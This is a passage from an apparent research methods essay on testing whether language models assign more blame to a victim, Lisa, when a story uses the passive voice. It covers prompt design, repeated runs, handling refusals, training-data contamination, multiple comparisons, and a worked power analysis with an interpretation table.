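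### Running the test

Each question should start a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off. If a model sees both versions of a story, it may infer the test's purpose and repeat its earlier answer, as half the participants in Young and Phillips's pilot did. Companies update their models with little notice, so the two versions should be run close together and in random order.

Answers vary between runs, so each prompt needs several runs. In Huang and colleagues' study, two answers to the same prompt typically differed by 0.2 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. The gender study collected five verdicts on each version of 150 posts, and on average 90 to 99 per cent of the verdicts agreed with the majority. Ten runs per prompt is a reasonable start for models this consistent.

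The format of the question should vary too, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that removing the instructions flipped more verdicts than retelling the story did. In Oh and Demberg's study, the largest open model made the same choice across all 16 formats only 12.6 per cent of the time. Both versions of a story should be tested in every format, so that any effect of the format on Lisa's blame is the same for both. With 40 stories, 2 versions, 4 combinations of gender, 3 formats and 10 runs, each measure takes 9,600 answers per model.

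Some of those answers will be refusals. In Oh and Demberg's replication, Llama 2 gave no usable answer about 20 per cent of the time, often writing that it couldn't choose between two groups of people. Adding the line "Never ever start your response with 'I'" to prevent refusals changed 87 per cent of Llama 2's choices and 12 per cent of those made by the much larger Llama 3.1. Forcing a model to answer may therefore change its judgement.

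Discarding refusals can also create a false effect. Suppose a model gives Lisa 10 per cent of the blame in half its runs and none in the other half, for an average of 5 per cent, whichever version it is given. If half of the "none" answers to the passive version then became refusals, such as "I won't assign blame to a victim", the average of the remaining answers would rise to 6.7 per cent, even though the model never assigned her more blame. The researcher should report how often each version produces a refusal and repeat the analysis with refusals of this kind counted as zero.

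The stories should be new, because a current model may have been trained on the Dan and Lisa stories, in print since 2016, and on the published result. Existing datasets of moral questions aren't a safe alternative. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 of them and found that the vast majority could be traced to three, all built mainly from Reddit posts and crowdsourced answers. If a model's training data included those, a test built on them could partly measure its memory. The researcher can still run the published stories as a separate set, to see whether the model handles them differently from new ones. Afterwards, the researcher can ask the model what the questions are measuring, as Hafer and colleagues asked people.

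With this many conditions, a researcher can easily find an apparent effect by chance. Twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one. The researcher should therefore choose one main comparison in advance. The obvious choice is to compare the percentage of the blame the model assigns to Lisa after the active version with the percentage it assigns to her after the full passive.

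### Why Cohen's d misleads

Studies of people often report an effect as Cohen's d, which measures it in standard deviations. For people, the standard deviation reflects how much readers disagree with one another. For a model, it may reflect only how much the answers vary between runs of the same prompt, which can be almost nothing. In the Dan and Lisa experiment, the standard deviation of the victim's share of the blame works out at about 13.5 percentage points, so a shift of 3.3 points gives a d of .24 and a shift of half a point would give a d of .04. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same half-point shift gives a d of 1.0, which conventionally counts as a large effect.

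It is better to compare the shifts in points on the same scale. This also shows how much more blame Lisa gets, which is what a user would care about.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs 40 pairs. For each pair, they average Lisa's share of the blame over all runs of each version, then subtract the active version's average from the passive version's. The 40 differences have a mean of 1.0 percentage point and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

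The standard error of the mean is 4/√40 = 0.63. With 40 pairs, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.02 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −0.3 to 2.3 points. The model may blame Lisa slightly more in the passive, or the wording may make no difference.

The human estimate is about 3.3 points, which lies outside that interval, and the researcher might conclude that the model is less sensitive than people. But the human figure is uncertain too, with an interval from 0.39 to 6.12. Its standard error is about 1.46. The gap between people and the model is 2.3 points, and its standard error combines both:

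√(0.63² + 1.46²) = 1.59.

The interval for the gap is therefore about −0.9 to 5.4 points, so the gap doesn't clearly differ from zero or from the human effect.

Adding pairs would show whether the model shifts at all. A test with 40 pairs would almost always detect a 3.3-point shift, but the shift must be at least 1.8 points for the chance of detecting it to reach 80 per cent. Having the same chance of detecting a 1-point shift would take about 130 pairs. To claim that the model doesn't shift, the researcher needs more than a failure to find a difference. They could require the whole confidence interval to lie within one point of zero. Even if the true shift were zero, they would need about 170 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of meeting that requirement.

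Extra runs help much less, because most of the variation comes from the stories. If single answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 3 points and the researcher already has ten runs per version, unlimited runs would only reduce the standard deviation of the 40 differences from 4 points to about 3.8.

Treating ten runs of 40 pairs as 400 separate pairs would also be a mistake. With the same figures, the interval would narrow to run from 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the shift would look statistically significant. The extra runs measure the model's response to these 40 stories more precisely, but they can't show how it would respond to others.

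More pairs wouldn't make the comparison with people much more precise either, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human data. Even with unlimited pairs, the interval for the gap between the model and people would run from −0.6 to 5.1 points. The human figure also comes from stories that differed in both content and grammar. For a fair comparison, people would need to read the same new stories as the model.

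How many people would that take? For two groups of equal size, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the usual approximation is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

With d = .24, this gives about 270 people per group, or 540 in all. Because the original experiment was small, it had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The new effect may well be smaller, since the new stories would differ only in grammar. If d were .15, the study would need about 700 people per group.

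A different design could reduce the number of people needed. Each person could read half the stories in the active and half in the passive, without reading any story twice, so that a general tendency to blame victims would affect both of that person's averages. If the two averages correlated at .5 across people, a study could detect a d of .24 with about 140 people in total. Some of them might notice the change in style, though, and guess what the study was about.

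### What each view would conclude

The table applies only if people and the model were given the same stories and there are enough pairs to distinguish a shift from no shift. "Complete" refers to prompts stating that the account is accurate and complete.

| Result | Judgements should not change with wording | Models should respond as people do | The choice of subject is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
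| Neither the model nor people shift | Passes | Passes | Acceptable, unless writers' choices turn out to be informative |
| People shift but the model doesn't | Passes | Fails as a simulated reader | Acceptable if the account is complete; otherwise it may be missing a cue |
| The model shifts about as much as people, even when the account is complete | Fails | Passes | Fails, because there are no missing facts to infer |
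| The model shifts only when the account may be incomplete | Fails, though telling it that the account is complete solves the problem | Passes if people do the same | Passes if writers' choices support a shift in that direction |
| The model shifts much more than people, or in the opposite direction | Fails | Fails | Fails unless data on writers justify a shift of that size and direction |
| The model shifts only when the agent is not named | No clear breach, because one version leaves out a fact | Depends on whether people shift too | Reasonable for guesses about what the writer knew, but weak grounds for blaming Lisa |
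| The shift disappears once runs with a wrong answer to "Who pushed whom?" are removed | Fails through misreading | Fails, unless people misread the story as often | Fails through misreading |
| Direct blame stays at zero, but the model rates avoidable causes as likelier when Lisa is the subject | Passes on blame, fails on its account of the cause | Passes if people show the same split | Fails if the account is complete |
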